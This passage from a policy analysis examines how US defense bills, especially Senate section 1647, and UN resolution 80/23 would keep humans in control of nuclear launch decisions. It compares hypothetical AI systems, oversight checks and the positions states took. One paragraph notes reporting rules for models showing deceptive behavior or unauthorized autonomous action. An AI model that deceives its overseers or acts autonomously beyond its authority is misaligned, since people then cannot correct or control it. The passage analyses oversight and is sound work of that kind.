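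Section 1647 is an actual prohibition, unlike the 2024 statement that AI "should not" compromise nuclear safeguards. It is broader than the Slotkin and Gillibrand bills in that it covers "autonomy" as well as AI. It defines autonomy as a capability that makes an action automatic, or self-governing within set limits, with minimal human oversight. Like the 2023 bill, it would therefore cover a device that fired missiles on fixed sensor readings. But it covers only the decision to launch, so it does not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets or carrying out a human's order.

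Some of the surrounding clauses make the ban less certain. The exception for "another statute" adds little in theory, since Congress can always override its own laws, but it might lead government lawyers to look for permission in a broadly worded law, such as an authorization to use force.

Subsection (j) limits the section's requirements to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI used in lethal targeting. A machine that decided to launch would presumably count as an autonomous weapon, but the definition requires the weapon to select targets as well as engage them, and people might have chosen every target in an automatic retaliation system years earlier. The lethal targeting category includes AI that supports a "decision to engage", which the section defines as a determination by a human official. A machine that replaced the official would not clearly be supporting such a decision. Exempting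 a launch machine on these grounds would be perverse, and the committee could easily prevent the argument by stating that subsection (j) does not limit the nuclear ban.

The rule of construction in subsection (k) is more troubling because it provides that nothing in the section prevents the "rapid development and deployment" of AI-based military capabilities in a national security crisis, a conflict or a war. Any decision to use nuclear weapons would come at such a time. Lawyers would have a good argument that a specific ban on one use still applies despite a general clause meant to prevent delays to weapons programs, but the clause covers the whole section and has no exception for nuclear launch.

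Subsection (k) also describes the section as temporary, until the technologies "mature" enough to need less direct oversight, but sets no date or test for this. Relaxing oversight makes sense for a drone, which might be given more autonomy as its record improves. It makes less sense for nuclear launch, because many people who want a human to make that decision would still want that if the software worked perfectly.

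All three texts also apply only to the Department of Defense. The president decides whether to launch, and White House staff work outside the department. An aide who asked a commercial language model whether to recommend a nuclear strike would not break any of these rules, unless the department had supplied or operated the tool.

### Who would check compliance

The bills rely on checks inside the Pentagon and reports to Congress. The table shows the checks each text would create for the uses it allows.

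| Check | Slotkin | Gillibrand | Section 1647 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written approval | The secretary, for waivers on autonomous weapons | An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or a more senior official, before deployment | The under secretary for research and engineering or another designated official, before development and before fielding |
| Testing | Results must accompany notice of a waiver | Realistic testing before approval | Testing overseen by the director of operational test and evaluation |
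| Records | No general duty | Logs for investigations and later reviews | Records of targeting data, decision logic and operators' actions, plus an incident repository |
| Regular notice to Congress | Within 5 days of a waiver | 15 days before first deployment of a category, or 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances | Annual report until 2037 |

These checks are mainly designed to test whether a permitted system works. A program office would not knowingly seek approval for a machine that decides to launch nuclear weapons. It is more likely to submit a planning or warning tool that begins as decision support and gains influence with each upgrade, until officers do little more than confirm its output. To catch that, reviewers would have to examine how people use the tool as well as its documented purpose.

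Under section 1647, the chief reviewer would be the under secretary for research and engineering, whose job includes getting new technology into service. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would be consulted. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, three senior officials, including the under secretary for policy, approve a system at each stage. The section would make the review permanent but give the decision to fewer officials. Each verification would last three years and would also cover a "substantially similar variant". Three years is a long time when suppliers may replace their models every few months, though the testing rules partly address this by requiring further tests when a system changes.

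The director of operational test and evaluation would be responsible for those tests. Congress created that office in 1983 so that someone other than the service buying a weapon would judge whether it worked. Under section 1647, the director would have to ensure that systems function in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", that testers look for unexpected behavior, and that updates do not damage critical safety features. Systems that pose a moderate or high risk to human life would have to meet all the requirements.

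The Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Hegseth had already ordered it in 2025 to reduce its staff by about half. An office that small could still sign off on tests, but it would have fewer people to design them, attend them or question the results, and would depend more on data from the services and contractors whose products it was judging. The section makes this dependence more likely by letting the director delegate the work. Nuclear command would be especially hard to test, because testers cannot stage a real attack and would need to build simulations good enough to expose a fault. If Congress adopted both the new duties and the budget cut, the office might be unable to do much of the independent testing the law required.

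The proposed incident repository could be more useful for nuclear safety than the approvals. The Pentagon would collect reports of malfunctions, near misses and cases in which a system chose the wrong target, even if nobody fired. It would model the repository on aviation safety reporting as far as practicable, and operators could raise concerns without fear of reprisal. False alarms are the nuclear equivalent of near misses, and a record of them would show how often people had to correct the software. But the section covers weapons and lethal targeting, so the Pentagon could decide that it did not have to include false alarms from warning systems.

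Logs can show that an officer approved a recommendation 20 seconds after it appeared, but not whether the officer weighed it. Section 1649 of the same bill would require research into how AI affects military skills, including the conditions that lead people to rely on it too much or lose trust in their own judgment. The Pentagon would have to send Congress an initial report within a year of enactment and longer-term findings within three years. Those findings could help reviewers decide how much time and independent information a person needs to check a recommendation, although the section does not single out nuclear crews or commanders.

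Two further sections of the Senate draft would help auditors find AI. Section 1652 would require contractors to give the Pentagon a machine-readable inventory of the AI in their products, including where each model came from and what any AI agents can read, change or run. They would have to deliver an updated inventory within 48 hours of a request. The requirement covers purchases in general, so an inventory could reveal a language model inside a nuclear communications product even if the seller did not describe the product as AI.

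Section 1634 would apply to companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, and that have either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or used a model from a company that has. They would have 72 hours to report acute national security risks, including deceptive behavior or unauthorized autonomous action by a model. The Pentagon would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. Gillibrand's bill has similar reporting rules but would generally give companies a week to report worrying model behavior.

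Neither section 1647 nor the two separate bills require an outside audit of the nuclear ban. The Pentagon's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office could each conduct one under their existing powers, and both have staff with the necessary clearances. Members of Congress would probably have to request it, because an annual report on hundreds of AI systems could easily cover nuclear launch in a single sentence.

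The committee applies more pressure elsewhere in the draft, where section 136 withholds money until the Pentagon reports on its plans for acquiring an airborne command post. A similar clause could withhold part of the nuclear command budget until the secretary certified which AI systems were in use and what they did. It would cost little and give Congress something specific to check.

### Whether the limits are too weak or unnecessary

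The Pentagon already says publicly that people, not AI, will make nuclear decisions, so by its own account the ban in section 1647 would take nothing away from commanders. The ban also fits the Pentagon's argument against Anthropic. If suppliers should not decide which lawful uses to allow, elected legislators are the obvious people to decide what is lawful.

That same position supports the view that a ban is unnecessary. Ian Stewart complained about the 2023 bill that people overplayed the risk of AI launching a weapon, and his complaint applies equally to the new bills. But the dispute with Anthropic weakened the case for relying on policy alone, because it showed how quickly an administration could turn against restrictions it disliked.

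The opposite criticism, that the committee's text restricts too little, is stronger. The Arms Control Association points out that the text largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The association also finds the protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. The committee left out Gillibrand's ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, and Section 1647 does not protect human oversight of nuclear planning. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, has warned that AI's speed may endanger that oversight.

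A complete ban on AI in targeting would prohibit software that could make a plan less destructive by checking target lists for errors or flagging a hospital near a proposed target. Gillibrand's wording might prohibit some of these tools. A rule that officers must choose every target and have time to examine the evidence would address the danger more precisely, but none of the texts contains such a rule for nuclear planning.

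### The House bill and the final negotiations

The House was working on its own version, H.R. 8800, at the same time. The House Armed Services Committee approved it on June 4 after heated debates on the Iran war and other subjects, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The full House passed it in July by 216 to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). It is unclear whether the House bill includes a ban on AI launch decisions like the Senate committee's.

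Section 1647 could become law even without a matching House provision. In 2024 only the House bill had a "human in the loop" clause, and negotiators replaced it with the softer statement that became law. They could likewise soften section 1647 by changing "may not" to "should not", or keep the ban and drop the testing rules around it. Its main advantage is that Republicans on the Senate committee accepted it in the base text, which the sponsors of the 2023 bill never achieved. Tension between Congress and the Pentagon may also help. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between the two, which gives members of both parties a reason to want more oversight.

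The two committees were still hearing from lobbyists in early October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). On December 3 Congress was still considering whether to add stricter controls on chip exports, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Congress could therefore still change or remove the nuclear clause. It has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than six decades, often in the last weeks of December. Any of these bills not enacted before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

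## Which systems each wording would reach

The US bills and the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command all aim to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but they restrict different things. Six hypothetical systems show how much depends on the wording:

- **Warning model:** a learned model that scores how likely it is that a warning is a real attack.
- **Options model:** a language model that drafts and ranks strike options for the president.
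- **Retargeting software:** a learned program that reassigns warheads among targets when a missile fails.
- **Message tool:** AI that checks launch messages for tampering or routes them through surviving links, without changing their content.
- **Handover system:** a fixed-rule device, modeled on the Soviet Perimeter system, that passes launch authority to a surviving crew after its sensors detect an attack. The crew still has to fire the missiles.
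- **Learned fuze:** a part of the warhead that uses a trained model to choose the moment of detonation.

The U.S. Senate version of the 2023 bill would cover autonomous weapons systems that lack meaningful human control when used to launch a nuclear weapon or pick targets for a launch. Slotkin's Senate bill, S. 4113, would ban AI "for the execution of launching or detonating" a nuclear weapon. Gillibrand's, S. 4656, has the same ban and would also ban AI for selecting targets. Section 1647 of the Senate committee's defense bill, S. 4784, would ban AI and "autonomy" for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, calls for "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems.

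In the table, "yes" means a text would forbid the system. The UN resolution forbids no system outright, so its column shows where it calls for human control. No court has interpreted the bills, and several answers are judgments about how a government lawyer would read them.

| System | 2023 bill | S. 4113 (Slotkin) | S. 4656 (Gillibrand) | S. 4784, section 1647 | UN resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
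| Warning model | No | No | No, but may need approval | Probably not | Human control |
| Options model | No | No | Unclear | Probably not | Human control |
| Retargeting software | Probably not | Probably | Probably | Probably not | Human control |
| Message tool | No | Probably | Probably for routing, no for security checks | No | Human control |
| Handover system | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear | Human control, hard to satisfy |
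| Learned fuze | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Not covered |

### Whether the handover system counts as AI

All three 2026 bills take their definition of AI from the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2022), a chapter of federal law on AI research. It begins with any "machine-based system" that, for objectives people have set, can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The handover system fits this description because people set its objective and its decision to transfer authority changes who can launch.

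The definition then says that AI systems perceive their environment, "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner", and "use model inference to formulate options for information or action". Sensors that register flash, shock and radiation perceive an environment in a loose sense. But a circuit that closes when the readings pass fixed thresholds has no obvious model, and it formulates no options because it can do only one thing.

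Whether the definition covers the handover system depends on whether the three steps are conditions or just a description of what AI usually does. A lawyer who wanted to include it would point out that the word "means" appears only in the opening. The U.S. Code also defines machine learning as one "application" of AI, in which systems improve from data "without being explicitly programmed". This implies that some AI is explicitly programmed, so fixed rules alone do not take a system outside the definition.

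The better argument is that the three steps are conditions. If they were not, a thermostat would count as AI. So would the ordinary fuze in a nuclear warhead, which senses altitude or impact and triggers the explosion, and Slotkin's ban would then forbid the use of every existing weapon. The opening of Congress's definition also closely matches one by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, which appears in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, a catalog of AI definitions. Where the OECD went on to say that AI systems have varying levels of autonomy, Congress put the three steps instead, which is modest evidence that it meant them to matter.

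A simple handover system is therefore probably not AI under these bills. A more elaborate system probably is AI if it combines many readings to estimate whether the capital has survived and then chooses among several crews. This result is perverse, because the law would restrict the system that uses more evidence but not the cruder one. Even the elaborate system might fall outside the two bans on execution, since it acts before anyone has ordered a launch.

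Other sections of the committee's bill, including one on security standards for AI agents, use a different definition, taken from the fiscal 2019 defense act. It includes systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, which describes the handover system much better.

Section 1647 avoids the problem by covering "autonomy" as well as AI, but it leaves open whether the machine or the crew makes the "decision to initiate the launch". If the crew is free to refuse, the crew makes that decision, and the machine only gives them the authority to launch. But if standing orders tell the crew to fire as soon as they receive that authority, the machine in practice decides the launch by transferring it. The ban in the 2023 bill, which does not mention AI, covers only weapons that select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", so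 it would not reach a system that needs a crew to turn keys.

Pentagon usage favors a lenient reading. Basumallik and colleagues cite a Congressional Research Service analyst's explanation of "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Under this explanation, a person has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which "can then operate autonomously". That would help a government argue, as it could under the 2023 bill, that a leader who armed the handover system had exercised control in advance. The standard may change, because the Arms Control Association reported that President Trump told the Pentagon in June 2026 to rewrite the directive.

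The UN resolution applies most clearly to the handover system, because it covers all nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate" AI. Nobody oversees the handover itself, which happens because the people who would oversee it may be dead. A government could answer that people are in control before and after the handover, since a leader activates the system and a crew fires the missiles.

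### What a ban on execution would catch

"Execution of launching" could mean the act of firing or everything between the president's order and the firing. Nuclear commanders usually use the second meaning. On that reading, Slotkin's bill would ban the message tool from routing a launch order, even though the tool could not start or redirect a launch.

The ban would also be awkward to apply. The tool could lawfully carry an order to stop firing or an order to a conventional unit, but not a launch order. A router that handles encrypted traffic generally cannot distinguish these orders. The Pentagon would have to give launch orders a separate path without AI or remove AI from the whole network. Either change might make communications less reliable after an attack, when a president might most need to end a war.

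A government lawyer would probably prefer the narrower meaning, which covers only the firing. That would exempt the router, but it would also exempt an AI that authenticated launch orders, where an error could pass a false order or block a real one. A better ban would prohibit AI from originating, authenticating or altering a launch order but still allow it to do the routing.

Gillibrand's bill partly solves the problem by exempting cybersecurity and "information assurance", including work to protect military networks from malicious cyber activity. The exception covers checking a message for tampering, but probably not finding a route around a relay station that a missile has destroyed.

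Retargeting software is harder to classify. Suppose the president orders a strike on 50 targets and two missiles fail in their silos. The software can assign spare missiles to the two uncovered targets. If there are no spares, it has to leave two targets out or take warheads from targets that were due to receive more than one. Both bans on execution would probably cover this work because it happens after the order. If the software had instead prepared backup assignments in peacetime, Slotkin's bill would not apply, but Gillibrand's ban on target selection might.

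Section 1647 would usually not restrict this software, because the president has already decided to launch. The exception would be software that fired a reserve missile not included in the president's order. The section refers to the launch of "a nuclear weapon", so each extra missile could require its own human decision. The 2023 bill would apply only if the software could fire without a crew.

The two execution bans most clearly cover the learned fuze, because both include "detonating". Gillibrand's bill accepts automated "timing of when to fire" in some semi-autonomous weapons, but only as an exception to its separate ban on autonomous weapons. A person could not choose the moment of detonation as a warhead fell at several kilometers a second, so the fuze would not take a decision away from anyone. The better reason to ban it is reliability, since an ordinary fuze is easier to test and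 a warhead that explodes at ground level produces far more fallout than one that explodes high in the air.

The "decision" in section 1647 must mean the choice to use the weapon. A literal reading would also cover the learned fuze, because a fuze initiates a detonation. But the section's ban on "autonomy" includes automatic actions, so that reading would ban ordinary fuzes too.

### The decision-support gap

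None of the four bills clearly forbids the warning model or the options model, although these two systems could do the most to lead a president to launch. The bans on execution apply too late in the sequence to reach them, and the 2023 bill covers only weapons.

Section 1647 is less clear because it bans AI "for" the decision to launch, and a lawyer could argue that a model advising the president is used for that decision. The rest of the committee's text supports a narrower reading. Where the drafters meant help with a decision, they wrote "support", as in a clause on AI capabilities that support "the decision to engage a target". The section also begins with a policy of maximizing the use of AI. The ban therefore covers decisions made by machines but not decision support.

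The options model would probably still have to pass the section's reviews and tests, since it supports a decision to engage. The warning model might not have to pass even those, because the section covers AI in lethal targeting and exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon could argue that a warning score is neither a weapon nor part of targeting.

Gillibrand's bill comes closest to restricting the model that drafts strike options. A strike option is largely a list of targets, so a model that drafts one seems to select them. But the bill lists "target recommendation for lethal operations" separately from the selection of nuclear targets. This supports the narrower reading of the ban, which would let the model draft any option as long as a person approved it. In practice, recommending targets would differ little from selecting them, because a president with six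 minutes and three options on a screen will choose among targets that the model found.

For uses that the secretary of defense designates as high-consequence, Gillibrand's bill also requires a named decision-maker or chain of decision-makers. These people must be trained in how the system fails, be able in practice to override it and, where technically feasible, have access to the information behind its main outputs. Such conditions suit systems that advise decision-makers better than a ban does. But the secretary would have to ensure that the conditions were met, and cannot require the president, who decides on nuclear strikes, to take the training.

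Two international pledges that the UN General Assembly cites in its resolution differ in the same way. China and the United States affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", wording that covers neither model. France and the United Kingdom promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. Their wording covers both models but requires only that people stay involved.

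### Whether limits should cover advice

A limit on launch alone is enough only if the person deciding has sound information. The UN General Assembly warned in the preamble to its resolution that AI could distort the setting in which people make decisions, shorten the time they have to decide, and produce hallucinations or misleading outputs. These problems could all arise before any ban on launch or execution applied.

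Even an accurate warning model could mislead a president because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a model flags 99 percent of real attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of false alarms, and that one alert in 10,000 is real. A million alerts would include 100 real attacks, of which the model would flag 99, and 999,900 false alarms, of which it would flag 9,999. About 99 percent of its flags would be wrong. These numbers are invented, and the same arithmetic applies to human analysts. But a president who heard that a "99 percent accurate" system had confirmed an attack could easily conclude that the attack was almost certainly real.

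The example also supports the main reply, that a broad ban would remove tools that could expose false alarms. The same model would correctly dismiss almost 990,000 false alarms. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 came from sunlight reflected off clouds. A model trained on enough similar images might have recognized the pattern, but it might have failed if nobody had seen that error before.

The statutory definition of AI probably covers conventional missile-tracking software, even though it does not cover the handover system. The tracking software fits a trajectory to sensor readings and predicts where the missile will land, which means it has a model and draws inferences from it. Under this definition, a blanket ban on AI in warning could also force the Pentagon to switch off software its officers already rely on.

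These objections defeat a total ban but not every limit on advice. One possible rule would let officers use an AI score as a reason to doubt a warning but not as one of the two independent sources needed to confirm it. The model would have to use separate data, because a model using the same corrupted data would repeat the mistake. The main risk is that a wrong score would lead officers to dismiss a real attack. The United States could then lose land-based missiles before it fired them, but it would still have its submarines. A country without secure submarines would have more to lose and might reject the rule. An attacker could also try to make a real strike look like a false alarm.

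The case for restricting the options model is stronger. Planners can add only small options during a crisis, so a ban on using AI to draft new ones then would have little downside. It would also keep the president from choosing a plan that no planner or lawyer had time to check.

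## The UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command

The UN resolution covers more of nuclear command than any of the US bills, but it does not bind any state. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Arms Control Association article *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) described it as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, although six have said publicly that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

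### How Mexico's draft became a resolution

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025. The NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026) dates Mexico's draft, A/C.1/80/L.56, to October 16. The draft went to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. Every UN member can vote there before the full Assembly votes. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta sponsored the draft with Mexico from the start, and ten more countries joined later, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland. Kazakhstan and Kiribati were both nuclear test sites during the Cold War.

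Mexico's delegate introduced the draft on October 30 and said that it had no budgetary implications and would not create any new mechanism or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). UN Transcripts uses speech recognition, so its record of what delegates argued is more reliable than its record of their exact words.

Negotiation made the text milder. Egypt voted for the resolution but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its ambition on disarmament and risk reduction, and that the nuclear-weapon states had rejected the text anyway. Switzerland praised Mexico for making the text more focused and balanced to win broader support (UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025)). Neither country said which passages had changed, but some phrases in the final version look like concessions, such as the request that states report "voluntarily"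 and "without prejudice to national security". Egypt and Zimbabwe objected to the phrase "possible risks" in the title, saying that the risks are real.

The committee approved the draft on October 31 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). Klare gives the right count but misdates the vote to November 6, and the NPT Briefing Book mistakenly prints the Assembly's later count next to the number of the committee draft. When the full Assembly voted a month later, there were three more votes in favor and one more against, from the Central African Republic, which had not voted in the committee. The only other opponents without nuclear weapons were Argentina and Burundi, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

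### What the four operative paragraphs ask for

A UN resolution opens with a preamble that gives reasons, followed by operative paragraphs that contain the requests and decisions. Resolution 80/23 has four operative paragraphs.

In paragraph 1 the Assembly "demands" that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. The paragraph names no states, but only the nine with nuclear weapons can comply. It does not define control or oversight, or set a minimum level of either. The word "maintained" implies that humans have control now, so any of the nine could claim to be complying already.

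Paragraph 2 is more specific but uses a weaker verb. The Assembly "urges" nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to adopt and publish policies stating that command systems using AI will stay under human control and oversight and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The second commitment is close to the ban on AI launch decisions in section 1647 of the US Senate committee's defense bill. The policies should also "operationalize" the commitments. This goes further than the one-sentence pledge in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, because a government would have to show how its officers and engineers put the principle into practice.

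States should then tell "relevant forums" what these policies are and how governments are carrying them out. This is the resolution's only request for information, and it is easy to avoid. The Assembly did not choose a forum, set a deadline or list what a report should contain, and a government can withhold anything it considers sensitive.

It is also unclear whether paragraph 2 covers all nine nuclear-armed states. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which limits the term to China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. UN documents often use the term in that sense. On that reading, the Assembly did not ask India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan to publish anything, although paragraph 1 applies to them.

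In paragraph 3 the Assembly stresses the "urgent need" for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which are steps, such as notifications or visits, that show a state's intentions without limiting its forces. It leaves this work to existing disarmament bodies, meetings of treaty parties and regional forums, without assigning a task to any of them. Switzerland voted for the resolution but complained that it did not specify how the follow-up should proceed. One obvious candidate for the work, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, operates by consensus and has not negotiated a treaty since the 1990s.

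Paragraph 4 put the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. It was the only paragraph that could take effect without the cooperation of the nuclear-armed states, because the Assembly controls its own agenda. Mexico or any other member could then propose a new text, but the Assembly did not ask the secretary-general for a report or schedule any meetings before the session. A separate Assembly resolution on military AI in general did arrange an exchange of views in Geneva.

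### Why the resolution does not bind states

The UN Charter allows the Assembly to make recommendations on principles of disarmament. Members have promised to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but not the Assembly's recommendations. The Assembly's decisions do bind the UN on internal matters such as the budget and the agenda. Wording a recommendation to members as a demand does not make it binding. In March 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw its forces from Ukraine, and Russia did not. The Security Council could in principle impose a binding rule on AI in nuclear command, but its five permanent members, each with a veto, are the five states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states.

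A resolution can contribute to binding law indirectly. Customary international law consists of practices that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to, and a widely supported resolution can be evidence of that belief. The International Court of Justice considered this argument in its 1996 advisory opinion, which the Assembly had requested, on whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was lawful. The court said that Assembly resolutions can sometimes help to show that a rule exists. But it found that the many resolutions condemning nuclear weapons did not prove that one existed, partly because several had passed with many negative votes and abstentions.

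Resolution 80/23 has the same weakness, since no state with a nuclear command system voted for it. The practice of the nuclear-armed states could still make human control a customary rule if they came to treat it as a legal duty, but at present they describe it as national policy. France, the United Kingdom and the United States are alert to arguments about customary law. In a joint statement explaining their votes, they rejected any suggestion that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons contributes to it (UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025)).

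The resolution's practical uses are political. Diplomats can copy its wording into later texts, and other governments can ask each nuclear-weapon state why it has not published a policy. The vote also led governments to explain their positions. India and Pakistan, which both abstained, each told the committee that humans should make decisions about using nuclear weapons.

### Positions of the nuclear-armed states

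The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs. One, in the preamble, warns that malfunctions, hacking, bias and false outputs in AI could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons. It passed by 94 votes to 8, with 47 abstentions. The other, the agenda paragraph, passed by 101 to 7, with 43 abstentions. The table shows the UN General Assembly record for the nuclear-armed states and for US allies under nuclear guarantees.

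| State | AI's technical flaws | 2026 agenda | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | No | No | No |
| Israel | No | No | No |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| China, India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belgium, Canada, Japan | Abstained | Yes | Abstained |
| South Korea | No | Abstained | Abstained |
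| The other 27 NATO members without nuclear weapons | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |

France, speaking also for the United Kingdom and the United States, said that the text did not adequately reflect the potential benefits of AI. It also repeated the three governments' pledges on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The Trump administration thus restated the Biden administration's 2022 pledge before the whole UN membership.

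The complaint about benefits is accurate. The preamble mentions AI's potential to help with disarmament, for example in verification, but not its potential to reduce false alarms or keep communications working after an attack. However, the complaint does not explain why the three voted no, since Australia and Switzerland made much the same point and voted yes, while India and Japan made it and abstained. The votes on the agenda paragraph are more revealing, because that paragraph contains no judgment about whether AI is good or bad. By opposing it, the three showed that they did not want the Assembly to keep discussing the subject. France and the United Kingdom did not oppose the broader resolution on military AI, so their objection seems to be to discussing nuclear command in particular.

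Russia explained its vote the day before and urged other delegations to vote no as well. It argued that AI in nuclear systems should not be separated from the wider strategic balance, and that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in any discussion. It also called the text premature because governments have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. The resolution indeed defines neither term, but one purpose of paragraph 3 is to develop common understandings, so the lack of definitions is also a reason to start talks. Russia did not make its own pledge to keep humans in control in its statement.

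China abstained on all three votes, even though the preamble cites its 2024 affirmation with the United States. RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. In a statement on October 30 about a Japanese disarmament resolution, China opposed uniform standards for nuclear transparency and said that each country should take transparency measures voluntarily, according to its own conditions. China would probably have the same concern about the request to publish policies on nuclear command.

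India said that AI in nuclear command was a complex subject on which governments lacked shared concepts. It added that AI could improve these systems and that the Assembly should not stigmatize a whole technology. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, since political leaders keep close control of the weapons and the country's defense AI industry is still young. If so, India has little immediate need to protect AI projects of its own. The paper still calls for India to upgrade its command network, which helps explain why the government would want to keep the option of using AI.

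Pakistan had nearly the opposite complaint, that the text was too narrow. It said that decision-support tools and autonomous weapons outside nuclear command could also cause escalation in regions with nuclear weapons. India's May 2025 missile strike near Pakistan's nuclear command centers is an example. Pakistan also objected that states differ in how much they disclose about these systems. Its delegate said Pakistan had voted for the agenda paragraph, but the official record lists it as abstaining.

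Israel and North Korea discussed other resolutions in their statements on October 30. North Korea's voting record is odd because it abstained on both paragraphs that were voted on separately, then voted against the whole text. It may have objected mainly to the demand in paragraph 1 or to the request for published policies.

### Allies under nuclear guarantees

The United States has promised to defend Australia, Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies, if necessary with nuclear weapons. These countries do not control the launch decision, but a failure in US nuclear command could put them in great danger. Of these countries, only Australia voted for the resolution. It said the text sent a useful signal about human control and the transparency that other countries expect, though it wanted more on AI's potential to reduce nuclear risk. It also encouraged Mexico to keep working with the nuclear-weapon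 states.

Japan praised Mexico's revisions and its willingness to listen, but abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. It supported putting the subject on the 2026 agenda, as did Belgium and Canada. South Korea voted against the paragraph about technical flaws. It did not explain that vote in its November 3 statement, where it discussed a different resolution.

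All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons abstained on the whole text. They probably wanted neither to vote against human control nor to break openly with the three nuclear powers in their alliance. Their opposition was mild for a nuclear vote at the UN. On the day the Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, 45 states voted against a resolution supporting the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The allies evidently see human control as much less of a threat to nuclear deterrence than the ban treaty, and Mexico or another sponsor could try to win some of them over.

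Belarus, which Russia has promised to protect with nuclear weapons, abstained on all three votes. Kazakhstan belongs to the same Russian-led military alliance but co-sponsored the draft.

A sponsor seeking more votes would have to start with the paragraph on technical flaws, which had less support than the rest of the text. Switzerland abstained on it because it mixes faults that any computer system can have with those specific to AI. The Swiss delegation also thought it might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. That criticism is reasonable, since the paragraph goes straight from misleading outputs to accidental nuclear use, while in most of the systems now under discussion a person would first have to believe the output and act on it.

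Adding more detail about AI's benefits might lose votes from other governments. Some supporters worried that a text on safer command would make nuclear weapons seem more acceptable. Zimbabwe said that its vote was not a license for any use of the weapons, and Iran said that reducing risk cannot replace disarmament. The drafters used the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" four times to reassure such governments.

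### Disagreement about its value

RSIS gives the most favorable assessment. Its analysts argue that the resolution created a platform for continuing dialogue in which rules and confidence-building measures could gradually develop. They also think nuclear-weapon states opposed it because even a nonbinding text can create expectations about their behavior. The votes against the agenda paragraph support that explanation. But "platform" seems too strong a term for an item on one session's agenda, especially since Mexico assured the committee that it was not proposing any new process. The item would need another decision to stay on the agenda after 2026.

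Klare calls this resolution and the one on military AI in general "pioneering efforts". He focuses on US opposition, which he links to President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. The link is convincing for the general resolution, because the United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but now objected to a "global governance regime". It is less convincing for the nuclear resolution, because France and the United Kingdom also opposed it, in a joint statement with the United States.

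ORF considers the resolution a constructive step but expects rivalry among the nuclear-armed states to limit its effect, since each has a growing incentive to use AI in its command network. Its analysts also argue that the debate has moved beyond keeping a human in the loop, because faster systems could leave leaders too little time to avoid a miscalculation. The preamble mentions this danger, but the operative paragraphs do not address decision time. A government could publish and follow the policy that paragraph 2 requests and still give its leader only a few minutes to decide.

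## Military AI declarations, summits and autonomous-weapons talks

Governments have also addressed nuclear weapons in wider efforts on military AI. Between February 2023 and February 2026, they issued five general texts: two versions of a US-led declaration and the outcome documents of three summits. Two of the five included a sentence on human control of nuclear use, but each time the next version left it out. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons may produce rules by 2028, but these would probably not apply to nuclear weapons.

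| Text | Sentence on nuclear use | Endorsing states | Endorsers among China, France, Russia, the UK and the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | Yes | The US alone | US |
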